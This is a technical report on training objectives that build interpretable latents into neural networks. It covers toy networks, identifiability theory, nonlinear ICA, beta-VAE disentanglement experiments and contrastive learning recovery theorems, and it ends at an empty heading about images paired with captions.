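# Training Objectives that Impose Interpretable Latents

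## What it means to build a theory into a model's latents

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate numbers, which ordinary training does not require to be interpretable. Most interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent after the network has been trained. A smaller body of work builds a theory of what the internal variables should be into the training itself. The theory might be a list of nameable concepts or the assumption that only a few variables matter at a time. The methods include contrastive objectives with mathematical guarantees, concept bottlenecks, latents structured according to scientific theories, sparse autoencoders, and networks trained to be sparse. With all of these methods, finding the imposed structure after training is weak evidence that it exists independently of the training objective.

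### A network small enough to follow by hand

Take four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Each reaches the network as two numbers, x₁ = 1 if the object is red and x₂ = 1 if it is round, with 0 otherwise. The task is to output 1 for objects that are red or round but not both. A network with two internal variables does this exactly:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
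output = h₁ − 2h₂

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Here h₁ and h₂ are *latents*, variables that a model computes between its input and output. Their values on a particular input are called *activations*.

| Object | x₁ (red) | x₂ (round) | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
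| Blue circle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red circle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The *architecture* is the form of the calculation, meaning how many latents there are, what feeds into what, and where the ReLUs go. Training sets the multipliers and offsets by lowering the *loss*, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the targets (here, for example, the squared error averaged over the four objects). *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes any deep learning system by its architecture, its data, its objective and its learning rule, which is the equation that updates the weights step by step. We can inspect all four, but it is hard to predict which internal variables training will produce.

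The latents here are easy to read. h₁ counts how many of the two properties an object has, and h₂ signals that it has both, so neither represents colour or shape alone. The red square and the blue circle produce identical activations, so no method could recover their colours from this layer. The network gives the same four answers with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and output h₁ + h₂, but its latents then stand for "red but not round" and "round but not red". The loss is zero for both solutions, so it doesn't favour either set of latents. This is an instance of a general result that the next section proves.

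### Where a theory can enter

Suppose someone holds that the network ought to have a variable for colour. One way to get it is to add a term to the loss, for instance λ(h₁ − x₁)², which grows as h₁ departs from redness. von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, a survey of ways to put prior knowledge into training, give the general form. Training looks for the function f that minimises

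λ_l Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ_r R(f) + λ_k L_k(f(xᵢ), xᵢ)

where L compares outputs with labels, R is a general-purpose regulariser, L_k measures how badly f violates the prior knowledge, and the λs set the weights. One of their examples concerns water density in a lake, which must not fall as depth increases. A penalty on predictions that break the rule needs no labels at all. Such terms usually constrain a model's outputs. The methods in this report apply the same device to its latents.

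On the toy network, the extra term conflicts with the task. If h₁ equals redness exactly, only h₂ is left to handle shape. When an object changes from square to circle, h₂ cannot rise for one colour and fall for the other, but the correct output rises for blue objects and falls for red ones. Training therefore has to compromise between the task and the extra term, and λ sets the balance. A third latent removes the conflict, but the network can then satisfy the extra term perfectly with a variable that does nothing. It can keep its two old latents, store redness in the new one, and multiply the new one by zero when computing the output.

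An alternative is to change the architecture so that the computation has to pass through the desired variables. Let the network first compute c₁ (colour) and c₂ (shape), and let everything afterwards see only those two:

output = c₁ + c₂ − 2·ReLU(c₁ + c₂ − 1)

The output can now get information about colour only through the colour latent, so that latent cannot go unused. The idea goes back at least to the knowledge-based artificial neural networks of the 1990s, which von Rueden and colleagues describe. The designers of these networks mapped each component of a logical rule to a particular neuron, perturbed the weights, and then refined the network by ordinary training. Nothing in this method ensures that a neuron keeps its original meaning once the refinement begins. Concept bottlenecks are a related modern approach.

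Giving a layer two variables does not ensure that one of them will represent colour. Training also has to specify what each variable should represent, usually through the data. The data can include colour labels, or it can be grouped into pairs that share a colour. For example, the network might be shown a red square with a red circle, then a blue square with a blue circle, and a latent would be rewarded for taking the same value within each pair and different values across pairs. The choice of pairs determines which differences the latent should ignore, in this case shape.

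These routes differ in how strictly they constrain the model. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026), a review of 212 studies on predicting faults and wear in industrial machines, explains the difference using the hypothesis space, the set of all functions a model could compute. Architecture is a hard constraint because it removes functions from that set. A loss term is a soft constraint because it leaves every function available but favours some of them. Training data only affects which of the available functions fits best. Real methods mix the three; a concept bottleneck typically needs the layer, the labels and a loss term that ties one to the other. The studies consistently reported better predictions than conventional baselines, but the review found too little evidence for some of the other advantages claimed over purely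 data-driven models, whose known weaknesses include poor generalisation and lack of interpretability. Better accuracy after adding a theory does not show that the model's internals have become easier to interpret.

### Features, concepts and directions

Here, a *concept* is a property that people can name and recognise, such as redness. A *feature* is a property of the input that a model represents, whether or not people have a word for it. In the first toy network, "has exactly a given number of the two properties" is a feature that English has no common noun for.

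A feature need not correspond to a single latent. The activations of a layer with *m* latents are the coordinates of a point in an *m*-dimensional space, and a direction in that space corresponds to a fixed weighted combination of latents. Under the *linear representation hypothesis*, networks encode concepts as such directions, and the activation vector on input x is roughly ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + …, where each ρ is the strength of one concept and each w is its direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) popularized the hypothesis, and many methods now assume it.

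*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects many concepts that appear as directions and several that do not. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) likewise points to growing evidence that many concepts lie along curved surfaces. The result can also depend on which concept researchers test. In a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, linear classifiers applied to the activations distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers tested for "my piece" against "your piece" instead, accuracy reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is testable only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. That seems right, so a method that assumes linearity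 everywhere goes beyond what anyone has shown.

The *superposition hypothesis* is the further claim that networks store more features than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions, with few features active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share a single latent h = f₁ − f₂. Reading ReLU(h) as f₁ and ReLU(−h) as f₂ recovers both features except when both are active and cancel, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.05 this readout accounts for about 95% of each feature's variance, while no linear readout accounts for more than half, however rare the features are. So sparse features can share a latent with little error, and a poor score from a linear classifier does not show that a feature is missing.

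### Factors in the data and variables in the model

"The true latents" can mean the factors that generated the data, which for the four objects are colour and shape, or the variables that a given network computes with, which in the first toy network are a count and a conjunction. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) traces the confusion partly to vocabulary. Researchers in causal representation learning assume that underlying factors produced the observations, and they study when a model can recover those factors. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, use "feature" for meaningful information in the activations and need not assume any such factors.

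Latents are *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions determine them up to a named ambiguity, such as order, scale or a linear map. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) divides identifiability in the same way. A representation is statistically identifiable if every successful training run yields the same one, up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches a latent component of the process that generated the data. For example, every run could learn the count and the conjunction without any of them recovering colour. The match is also hard to measure reliably. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) describes a standard disentanglement score that stays perfect when nine of ten factors have been lost.

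The aims can coincide. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about how labels and latents cause one another, supervised training produces representations that are linear in the true latents, provided the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are latents. With sparsity and some further conditions, the individual latents can be recovered even from a smaller representation. The toy network shows why such assumptions are needed. Its labels are the same for red squares and blue circles, so nothing in training requires the network to distinguish them.

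Interpretability can also fail by finding structure that the network doesn't use. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, describes a hypothetical network whose two inputs always fall on a complicated curve, although none of the network's computations use that fact. Anyone who studies the activations will find the curve, because activations are only transformed inputs. The curve is real structure in the data, but it is wrong as an account of what the network does.

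We can test whether a network uses a latent with an *intervention*, which means setting the latent to a chosen value and observing how the output changes. Take the red circle from the examples above. In the three-latent network that ignores its colour variable, switching that variable from 1 to 0 leaves the output at 0. In the network with the colour-and-shape layer, the same switch moves the output to 1, the correct answer for a blue circle. A classifier trained to read colour off the latents would score perfectly on both networks, so it would not reveal this difference. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work which found that how easily a property can be read from a language model does not correlate with how much the model's task depends on it. In a pilot study, they also annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than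 the reported evidence supports.

It also matters whether the network itself uses the latents. A *native latent* is one that the network uses to produce its output, like c₁ above. A *post-hoc method* fits new variables to a network's activations after training. Sparse autoencoders, for example, reconstruct activations from a few active latents out of a large dictionary. The network runs without these variables, so how they relate to its computation is an open question in each case. The Apollo post illustrates this with the same four coloured shapes. Suppose that a network's later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four latents should still learn one latent per object, such as "red circle", because one active latent is sparser than two. This is a thought experiment, but the reasoning follows directly from the sparsity penalty.

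### Revealing and manufacturing

A method *reveals* structure in a model's latents if that structure was already present in the data, or in the network before anyone imposed a constraint, and *manufactures* it if the structure exists only because of the constraint.

A training objective can create structure that is not in the data. For example, if a layer of ten latents must have exactly one active on every input, training it on random noise produces ten categories. These may be stable enough to name, but they exist because the constraint requires ten. The usual check is a *null model*, a randomised comparison that lacks the structure in question. Researchers scramble the data or give the network random weights, then apply the same method again. If the structure appears just as strongly, the original result is no evidence that the data or the trained network contained it.

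A loss term that yields a colour latent reveals something about the data, because colour is a real property of the four objects. It does not show that the unconstrained network was using colour all along, and in fact that network could not distinguish a red square from a blue circle.

When a designer builds a native latent for colour into a bottleneck, the open question is whether the variable means what its label says, not whether the network already contained it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of data points, so learning a concept means aligning the set the model induces with the set people have in mind. These sets may differ. Even if they match, the latent can carry information about something other than the concept. Suppose the colour latent takes the value 1.0 for red squares,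 0.9 for red circles and 0 for anything blue. A threshold of 0.5 picks out exactly the red objects, but later layers can still use the difference between 1.0 and 0.9 to tell squares from circles.

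## Why fitting the data does not determine the latents

The task with the four coloured shapes had two perfect solutions with different latents, and more data would not have helped choose between them. Most models that learn latents from data have the same problem. Fitting the data determines almost nothing about the latents when a model generates data from unknown latents, but it determines much more when a model predicts one of many possible answers.

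### Rotating two latents

Suppose two latents generate a set of images, with z₁ controlling the size of an object and z₂ its brightness. They are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A function called the *decoder* turns each pair of values into an image. Now rotate every pair by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2
u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The point (1, 0) moves to about (0.71, 0.71). The probability density of the original pair is

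p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

The joint density of two independent standard normal latents depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so the rotated latents u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard normals. If the decoder first rotates each pair back and then proceeds as before, the new model produces the same images with the same probabilities. But raising u₂ alone makes the object both larger and brighter, so the new latents no longer separate size from brightness. Rotating by any other angle would also leave the distribution of images unchanged.

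This is an old problem in statistics. For linear decoders, it arises when the latents are Gaussian, and non-Gaussian latents remove it, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are uniform between −1 and 1, the pairs fill a square, which the rotation turns into a diamond. At the diamond's top corner, u₂ is 1.41 and u₁ can only be 0, so the rotated latents are no longer independent. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) therefore searches for the linear map that makes the latents independent. Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019) state in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* that ICA recovers the true latents if at most one of them is Gaussian. Only their order and scale remain undetermined, as Lyu and Fu (2022) note in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based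 Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*.

### Nonlinear mixtures

Pixels are rarely a linear function of properties such as size, so a realistic decoder has to be nonlinear, and requiring the latents to be independent is then not enough to determine them. If nothing limits the decoder, there are always infinitely many solutions, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998) and in a fuller article the following year.

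The proof builds independent latents out of any data at all, and Gresele and colleagues go through the steps. Take people's height and weight, which are correlated. Replace height by the person's height percentile, y₁. Then replace weight by the person's weight percentile among people of the same height:

y₂ = P(weight ≤ w | height = h)

At every height, y₂ is uniform between 0 and 1, so it is independent of y₁. Together the two numbers determine height and weight exactly, so they are a complete set of independent latents. Starting from weight instead gives a different set. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the result absurd, since independence alone would let us treat any observed variable as one of the independent components.

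Many more solutions follow from these two. The pairs (y₁, y₂) fill a square evenly, and any area-preserving rearrangement of the square keeps them even. For example, we can rotate each point in a disc inside the square about the disc's centre, by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. This gives a new pair of independent latents, each of which mixes the old ones in a complicated way. Assuming non-Gaussian latents doesn't help, because we can rescale each latent nonlinearly to give it any distribution we like.

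### Disentanglement and the β-VAE

Machine learning researchers have studied this problem as *disentanglement*. The term has no single accepted definition, but it usually means that changing one underlying factor of the data should change only one latent. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data alone. For any two or more independent latents with a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve their joint distribution but make every new latent depend on every old one.

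We can build such a map from the rotation. For two independent latents that are uniform between 0 and 1, converting each coordinate of the point (0.84, 0.50) to the standard normal value at the same percentile gives (1, 0). Rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), and converting back gives (0.76, 0.76). The new latents are again uniform and independent, but each depends on both old ones. Linear ICA avoids this problem only because it is restricted to linear maps, which excludes this curved one. Even if a method finds the true latents, another model fits the same data equally well, and the method's answer is completely entangled relative to that model's latents.

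The theorem applies to arbitrary data. Real images might have some structure that a particular method exploits, and several methods did seem to work. The best known is the β-VAE, a variant of the *variational autoencoder* (VAE). In a VAE, an encoder network takes an image x and outputs a mean and a variance for each latent, and a decoder rebuilds the image from a random draw z from that distribution. Training a β-VAE maximises

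E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second contains the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the encoder's distribution q(z|x) is from a fixed prior p(z), usually independent standard normals. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE, as *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) explains. A higher β limits how much information the latents can hold about each image, which is meant to make separate latents represent independent factors. It also makes reconstruction less accurate, a drawback that *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) tries to overcome.

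The prior is the same distribution that the 45-degree rotation left unchanged, so rotating the encoder's distribution along with the latents doesn't change the KL term. Any preference for particular axes must therefore come from elsewhere, for example from the convention that the encoder adds noise to each latent separately.

Locatello and colleagues tested the β-VAE and five related methods on seven image data sets with known factors. They trained each method on each data set at six regularisation strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength. This produced more than 12,000 models, all with ten latents and the same architecture. They scored each model on six disentanglement metrics, one of which compares how much the best and second-best latents reveal about each true factor.

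On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a run with a good seed and a poor setting beat a run with a bad seed and a good setting.

Some of the models scored well, but all six metrics need the true factors or a large number of labels. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably pick out the good models. The researchers also tried choosing a setting on one data set and reusing it with a new seed. This is how often the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model:

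| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The bottom right cell is the closest match for someone with unlabelled data, and its result is barely better than chance. So if someone used a metric that depends on labels to pick a well-disentangled model, the success is partly due to the labels.

They also found that stronger regularisation generally made the encoder's sampled latents less correlated, as the methods intended. But researchers normally use the encoder's means as the representation, and for most methods the means became more correlated. A training objective can therefore impose a property on the sampled latents without imposing it on the means that people interpret.

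The experiments used simple data sets and only six settings per method, so some methods might do better with more tuning. I don't expect tuning to remove the main difficulty, which is recognising a good model without labels.

### What a predictor determines

Classifiers and language models leave less open, because each input comes with an answer to predict. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models whose last layer of latents forms a vector f(x), with another learned vector g(y) for each possible answer y. The score of an answer is the inner product of the two vectors, and the model turns scores into probabilities:

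p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

The sum runs over all possible answers. Standard image classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2, where y is the next word or word fragment (*token*). If two such models give the same probabilities for every input and answer, and a further condition holds, then f′(x) = A f(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for all inputs.

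The proof is short. Dividing the probabilities of two answers a and b cancels the sum, and taking logarithms leaves

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x)

This is one linear equation relating f(x) to f′(x). With M latents, M such equations determine f′(x) from f(x), provided that the differences between answer vectors are linearly independent in both models. Roeder and colleagues call this the *diversity condition*, and it requires at least M + 1 possible answers. GPT-2 easily meets it, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer latents in its last layer. The coloured-shape network has two latents, so it would need at least three possible answers. It has only two, and its two solutions differ by more than a linear map.

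A numerical example shows which changes to the latents the theorem does not rule out. Let f = (2, 1) and g = (1, 3), so the score is 2·1 + 1·3 = 5. Doubling the first latent and halving the second gives f = (4, 0.5), and changing g to (0.5, 6) keeps the score at 5. Replacing the first latent by the sum of both gives f = (3, 1), and with g = (1, 2) the score is still 5. In general, multiplying every f by an invertible matrix A and every g by the inverse transpose of A changes no score. If the original latents stood for colour and shape, the first latent in the mixed version stands for colour plus shape, and both versions fit the data equally well.

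Some structure survives any linear map. For instance, parallel directions stay parallel, though right angles may change. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to language models that have different numbers of latents or fail the diversity condition. In that case, only the parts of f and g that affect the scores must match linearly. If every answer vector has a zero in its third position, the third latent can take any value without affecting the scores. The paper also proves that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all the models with a given output distribution or in none. This supports looking for concepts as directions, but not interpreting individual latents.

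Real models never match each other exactly, so Roeder and colleagues measured how similar trained models' representations are using canonical correlation analysis, which gives 1 if two representations are linear maps of each other and 0 if they are uncorrelated. In a simulation with 18 classes and two latents, the score rose to its maximum during training. For models that matched the top and bottom halves of small photographs, it rose with more data and wider networks. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the models' last layers were much more similar to each other than their layers at three earlier positions, which the theorem does not cover.

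Nearly equal predictions do not guarantee similar latents. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) built pairs of models in which the inputs of each class cluster around that class's answer vector, then rearranged the clusters in one model of each pair. As the answer vectors grow longer, both models become almost certain of the same answers and the KL divergence between their predictions goes to zero, but their latents stay as far from a linear match as before. The researchers also found substantial differences between the latents of some image classifiers that performed similarly well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. In synthetic experiments, wider networks had more similar latents. The theorem therefore helps to explain why trained models tend to agree linearly, but it does not guarantee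 that they will.

Even with perfect agreement, the predictions do not determine the individual axes, so another constraint is needed. Labels can fix the axes by tying a latent to a named concept. Auxiliary data, such as pairs of inputs that share a factor, can do so through contrastive training. Sparsity can do so by favouring axes on which few latents are active. For example, a penalty on the sum of absolute values is 1 for the point (1, 0) and about 1.41 after a 45-degree rotation. Each constraint is an assumption about what the latents should be, and fit to the data cannot test it because the rejected alternatives fit equally well.

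### Reasoning strategies in a language model

Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) met the same problem in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, when they tried to give a language model a latent z that selects its strategy. For example, to add 3, 7, 2 and 8, a model can work from left to right (10, 12, 20) or add in pairs (10 and 10, then 20). In their design, one component chooses z from the problem x, and another writes the solution y from x and z. The solutions should have the same distribution as the original model's when averaged over z.

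One benchmark contains six kinds of task, including sorting, pathfinding and linear equations, with three strategies for each. Two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, were first trained on a mixture of all the strategies. After this training, a linear classifier could already identify the strategy from the models' activations at many points in a solution.

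With standard VAE-style training, the models kept producing valid solutions, but z still went unused or did not correspond to the strategies. The original model already produces the right distribution without z, so a version that does not use z achieves the best possible value of the standard objective. In Altabaa and Lafferty's analysis, the loss contains terms for fit and complexity, plus (β − 1)·I(Y; Z|X), where I(Y; Z|X) is the information z carries about the solution beyond what the problem already gives. This term vanishes at β = 1 and penalises an informative latent when β is above 1.

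Lowering β is not enough either. In one set of runs from random weights, the standard objective stayed weak at β = 0.1 and 0.01. A latent can also be informative about the wrong property of a solution, such as its length or formatting.

Altabaa and Lafferty succeeded by also assuming that strategies show up where the text is hard to predict. For example, both ways of adding the four numbers begin with 3 + 7 = 10, and the choice becomes visible only at the next step. That step is hard for the original model to predict, while much of what follows is routine. They therefore measured reconstruction relative to the original model's loss and gave more weight to the tokens that were hard for it to predict. With this objective, reusing a value of z on a new problem of the same kind tended to produce the same strategy, and the solutions remained valid. Giving more weight to the easily predicted tokens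 instead weakened the effect.

The strategies in this experiment were real structure because the researchers had trained them into the models, and the researchers had reference labels to check the result against. Open-ended reasoning has no such labels, and it is still unknown whether the surprising tokens there mark changes of strategy or something else.

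## Contrastive training that recovers latents under stated assumptions

When latents are mixed nonlinearly, infinitely many sets of independent latents fit the data. *Contrastive learning* narrows them down by using information about which observations belong together. A network learns to tell real pairings from artificial ones, and under certain assumptions its latents match the ones that generated the data.

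### Telling true pairs from shuffled ones

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2019) adds an *auxiliary variable* u, observed with each data point x. It could be the time, the previous observation, a class label or the sound that goes with an image.

Take a film in which the size of an object (s₁) and its brightness (s₂) fluctuate, more at some times than at others. Each frame x is an unknown invertible function of these two *sources*, the latents that generated the data, and u is the segment of the film that the frame comes from. The main assumption is that the sources are independent within each segment:

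log p(s|u) = q₁(s₁, u) + q₂(s₂, u)

The true pairs (x, u) are frames with their own segment labels. Shuffling the labels gives an equal number of false pairs. A classifier then learns to output r(x, u), the logarithm of the odds that a pair is true. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best possible output is

r(x, u) = log p(x, u) − log p(x)p(u) = log p(x|u) − log p(x)

For example, if a frame is three times as common in one segment as in the whole film, pairing it with that segment gives odds of 3 to 1, so r is log 3, about 1.1.

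The unknown mixing function cancels out of this formula. If it stretches a small region of source values to twice its area, it halves the density there, but it does so in every segment and in the film as a whole. The ratio of p(x|u) to p(x) is therefore the same as the ratio of p(s|u) to p(s), which gives

r(x, u) = q₁(s₁, u) + q₂(s₂, u) − log p(s)

The last term is the same for every segment, so it disappears too if we feed the same frame to the classifier with two different segment labels and subtract one output from the other. This leaves a function of s₁ plus a function of s₂, computed without knowing how the sources were mixed.

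### Two Gaussian sources in three segments

Suppose both sources are Gaussian with mean zero, and that their inverse variances are (1, 1) in segment A, (2, 1) in segment B and (1, 3) in segment C. The log-density of such a source with inverse variance λ is ½ log λ − ½ log 2π − ½λs². Subtracting the output for segment A from the other two gives

r(x, B) − r(x, A) = ½ log 2 − ½s₁²
r(x, C) − r(x, A) = ½ log 3 − s₂²

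If the differences for some frame are −0.15 and −3.45, then s₁² is about 1 and s₂² is about 4. The sources themselves could be (1, 2), (−1, 2), (1, −2) or (−1, −2). A zero-mean Gaussian is symmetric in every segment, so the classifier gives the same output for all four points and the signs can't be recovered.

This calculation used the inverse variances. In general, each difference has the form c − ½(a·s₁² + b·s₂²), where a and b are the changes in the two inverse variances. If we don't know the variances, we don't know a, b or c, so we can recover the squared sources only up to an unknown linear map and shift. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove the same for a wider family of distributions, with other functions in place of the squares.

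They suggest finding the remaining linear map with linear ICA, which requires the squared sources to be independent over the whole film. In this example the squared sources are slightly dependent, with a covariance of about −0.04 if the segments are equally long. Many segments with independently changing variances would fix this.

The example also shows why u has to vary enough. With segments A and B alone, we would learn nothing about s₂. Three segments are also too few if the variances always change together. With inverse variances (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), both differences depend only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the origin. Rotating the sources doesn't change that distance, so the rotation problem from the previous section remains. For n sources of this kind, we need n linearly independent changes in inverse variance, which requires at least n + 1 segments.

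### Recovering the sources one by one

If u changes the sources' distributions in richer ways, the linear ambiguity disappears. Hyvärinen and colleagues have the network compute r(x, u) as a sum of terms, each of which depends on u and only one latent yᵢ. At the optimum, this sum equals the expression for r in terms of the true sources. Differentiating both sides with respect to y₁ and then y₂ makes the network's side zero, because no term contains both latents. Each value of u then gives a linear equation whose unknowns describe how the sources depend on y₁ and y₂ together. With 2n + 1 sufficiently different values of u, all these unknowns must be zero, so each source depends on a single latent. The network has then recovered every source up to order and an invertible rescaling.

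"Sufficiently different" is a condition on the first and second derivatives of each source's log-density. For n sources, these derivatives form a vector of 2n numbers at each value of u. Subtracting one of these vectors from the other 2n must leave linearly independent vectors. Gaussian sources whose variances change can never satisfy this condition. Their derivatives are −λs and −λ, where λ is the inverse variance, and the ratio between them is always the same at a given s, so each source contributes only one of the two independent directions the proof needs.

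The theorem also requires the learned map from x to the latents to be invertible. The researchers did not enforce this in their simulations, which mixed five sources through a random network and used about 65,000 data points. Their method still performed about as well as an earlier one designed for time segments.

A second recording of the same sources can also serve as u. Gresele and colleagues prove this for two instruments that mix the sources differently, provided that noise changes the sources in at least one recording and does so in a sufficiently varied way. The method recovers the sources from a recording that is free of noise, but if both are noisy, it can undo only the mixing and not the noise.

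### Few samples and dependent sources

These proofs assume unlimited data. Lyu and Fu derive an upper bound on the error for N samples, where the error measures how much each source depends on more than one latent. The bound is proportional to 1/σ², where σ measures how diversely u changes the sources, so halving σ quadruples the bound. If the network can represent the right function exactly, the bound shrinks roughly as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as much data. Otherwise, part of the bound remains however much data there is.

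A larger network can represent more functions but also overfits more easily. Lyu and Fu tested this with two sources, five time segments, and either 5,000 or 10,000 samples. Recovery improved as they widened the network's layers from 4 units to 64, then got worse from 64 to 512. They found a similar pattern when they used latents learned from brain recordings to predict whether a person's eyes were open. The true sources of those recordings are unknown, so the prediction error is only indirect evidence of recovery.

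Dependence between the sources is harder to notice. Suppose brightness in our film always equals size plus a separate fluctuation, and size and the fluctuation are the two Gaussian variables of the worked example. The method then recovers the squares of size and of the fluctuation. It fits the data perfectly, but brightness is not among its latents. More data would not reveal the mistake, because the recovered latents are independent in every segment.

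A badly chosen u can also make the sources dependent, so a useful u has to add information that x does not already contain. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the example of using a measurement x₁ = s₁ + s₂ as u. Once u is known, s₁ must equal u − s₂, so the sources are no longer independent.

### InfoNCE

Most contrastive learning in practice compares data points with each other. A *positive pair* consists of two related observations, such as neighbouring video frames, and *negatives* are observations drawn at random. The *InfoNCE* loss for an observation x with a positive partner x⁺ is

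−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here f is the encoder, τ is a constant called the temperature, and the sum runs over the negatives x⁻. The encoder's outputs usually have length 1. For instance, with τ = 1, an inner product of 1 for the positive pair, and an inner product of 0 for each of two negatives, the fraction is e/(e + 2), or about 0.58, and the loss is about 0.55. Training lowers the loss by moving the latents of related observations together and those of unrelated ones apart.

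Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, prove that this loss can recover the true latents up to a rotation or reflection. They make four main assumptions:

- The true latents are spread uniformly over a sphere.
- An invertible function turns them into observations.
- Given one member of a positive pair, the density of the other's latents is proportional to exp(κ z·z⁺), so it falls as the angle between them grows.
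- The encoder is flexible enough, and the number of negatives goes to infinity.

As the number of negatives grows, the loss approaches a cross-entropy that is lowest when the encoder's distribution over partners equals the true one. Both distributions are proportional to the exponential of an inner product, so the learned latents must then have the same inner products as the true ones, up to a constant factor. A map of the sphere that preserves inner products can only rotate or reflect it.

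This result goes beyond the linear identifiability of predictors in the previous section, which relates one trained model to another. It matches the learned latents to the factors behind the data, but only under the theorem's assumptions about those factors, and it leaves the individual axes undetermined. To determine the axes, Zimmermann and colleagues replace the inner product with a distance that changes under rotation, such as the sum of absolute differences, and assume that the true pairs follow the same distance. If the latents fill a box evenly, only their order, signs and scale remain unknown.

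The theory was tested on 3DIdent, a set of 250,000 computer-generated images of an object under a spotlight. Ten latents control the object's position, rotation, colour and lighting. The table gives R², which measures how well a linear map of the learned latents predicts the true ones, and a matching score, which is the average correlation between individual true latents and their learned counterparts.

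| How the positive pairs were made | Latent space assumed by the encoder | R² | Matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby latents (normal distribution) | Box (correct) | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Nearby latents (normal distribution) | Unbounded | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Nearby latents (normal distribution) | Sphere | 65.7% | 42.4% |
| Standard image augmentations | Sphere | 45.5% | 46.3% |

Supervised training on the true latents reached an R² of 98.7%, so the first row is close to the best possible result. In the second row, the encoder recovers the latents up to a linear map but does not identify the individual axes. Rotating a box would move its corners outside the original boundary, but an unbounded space has no boundary to rule out rotations.

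Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that latents can still be recovered when the assumptions are severely violated. Their simulations with ten latents support this for linear recovery, with R² above 98% under every mismatch in their main comparison. But R² fell sharply once the latents as a whole were more concentrated than the positive pairs, because positives and negatives then look alike.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to common practice. Researchers usually make positive pairs by altering an image, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and use an encoder with outputs on a sphere. That combination recovered less than half of the variance, so the theorem only weakly explains why ordinary contrastive learning works so well on photographs. Researchers also cannot test the theorem directly on photographs, because nobody knows their true latents.

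Knowledge about the data can help in choosing the loss. The same researchers used outlines of pedestrians from driving videos, where only a few properties change much between neighbouring frames. For frames 0.05 seconds apart, a loss that assumed such sparse changes had a matching score of 77%, compared with 58% for one that assumed normally distributed changes.

### Images paired with captions

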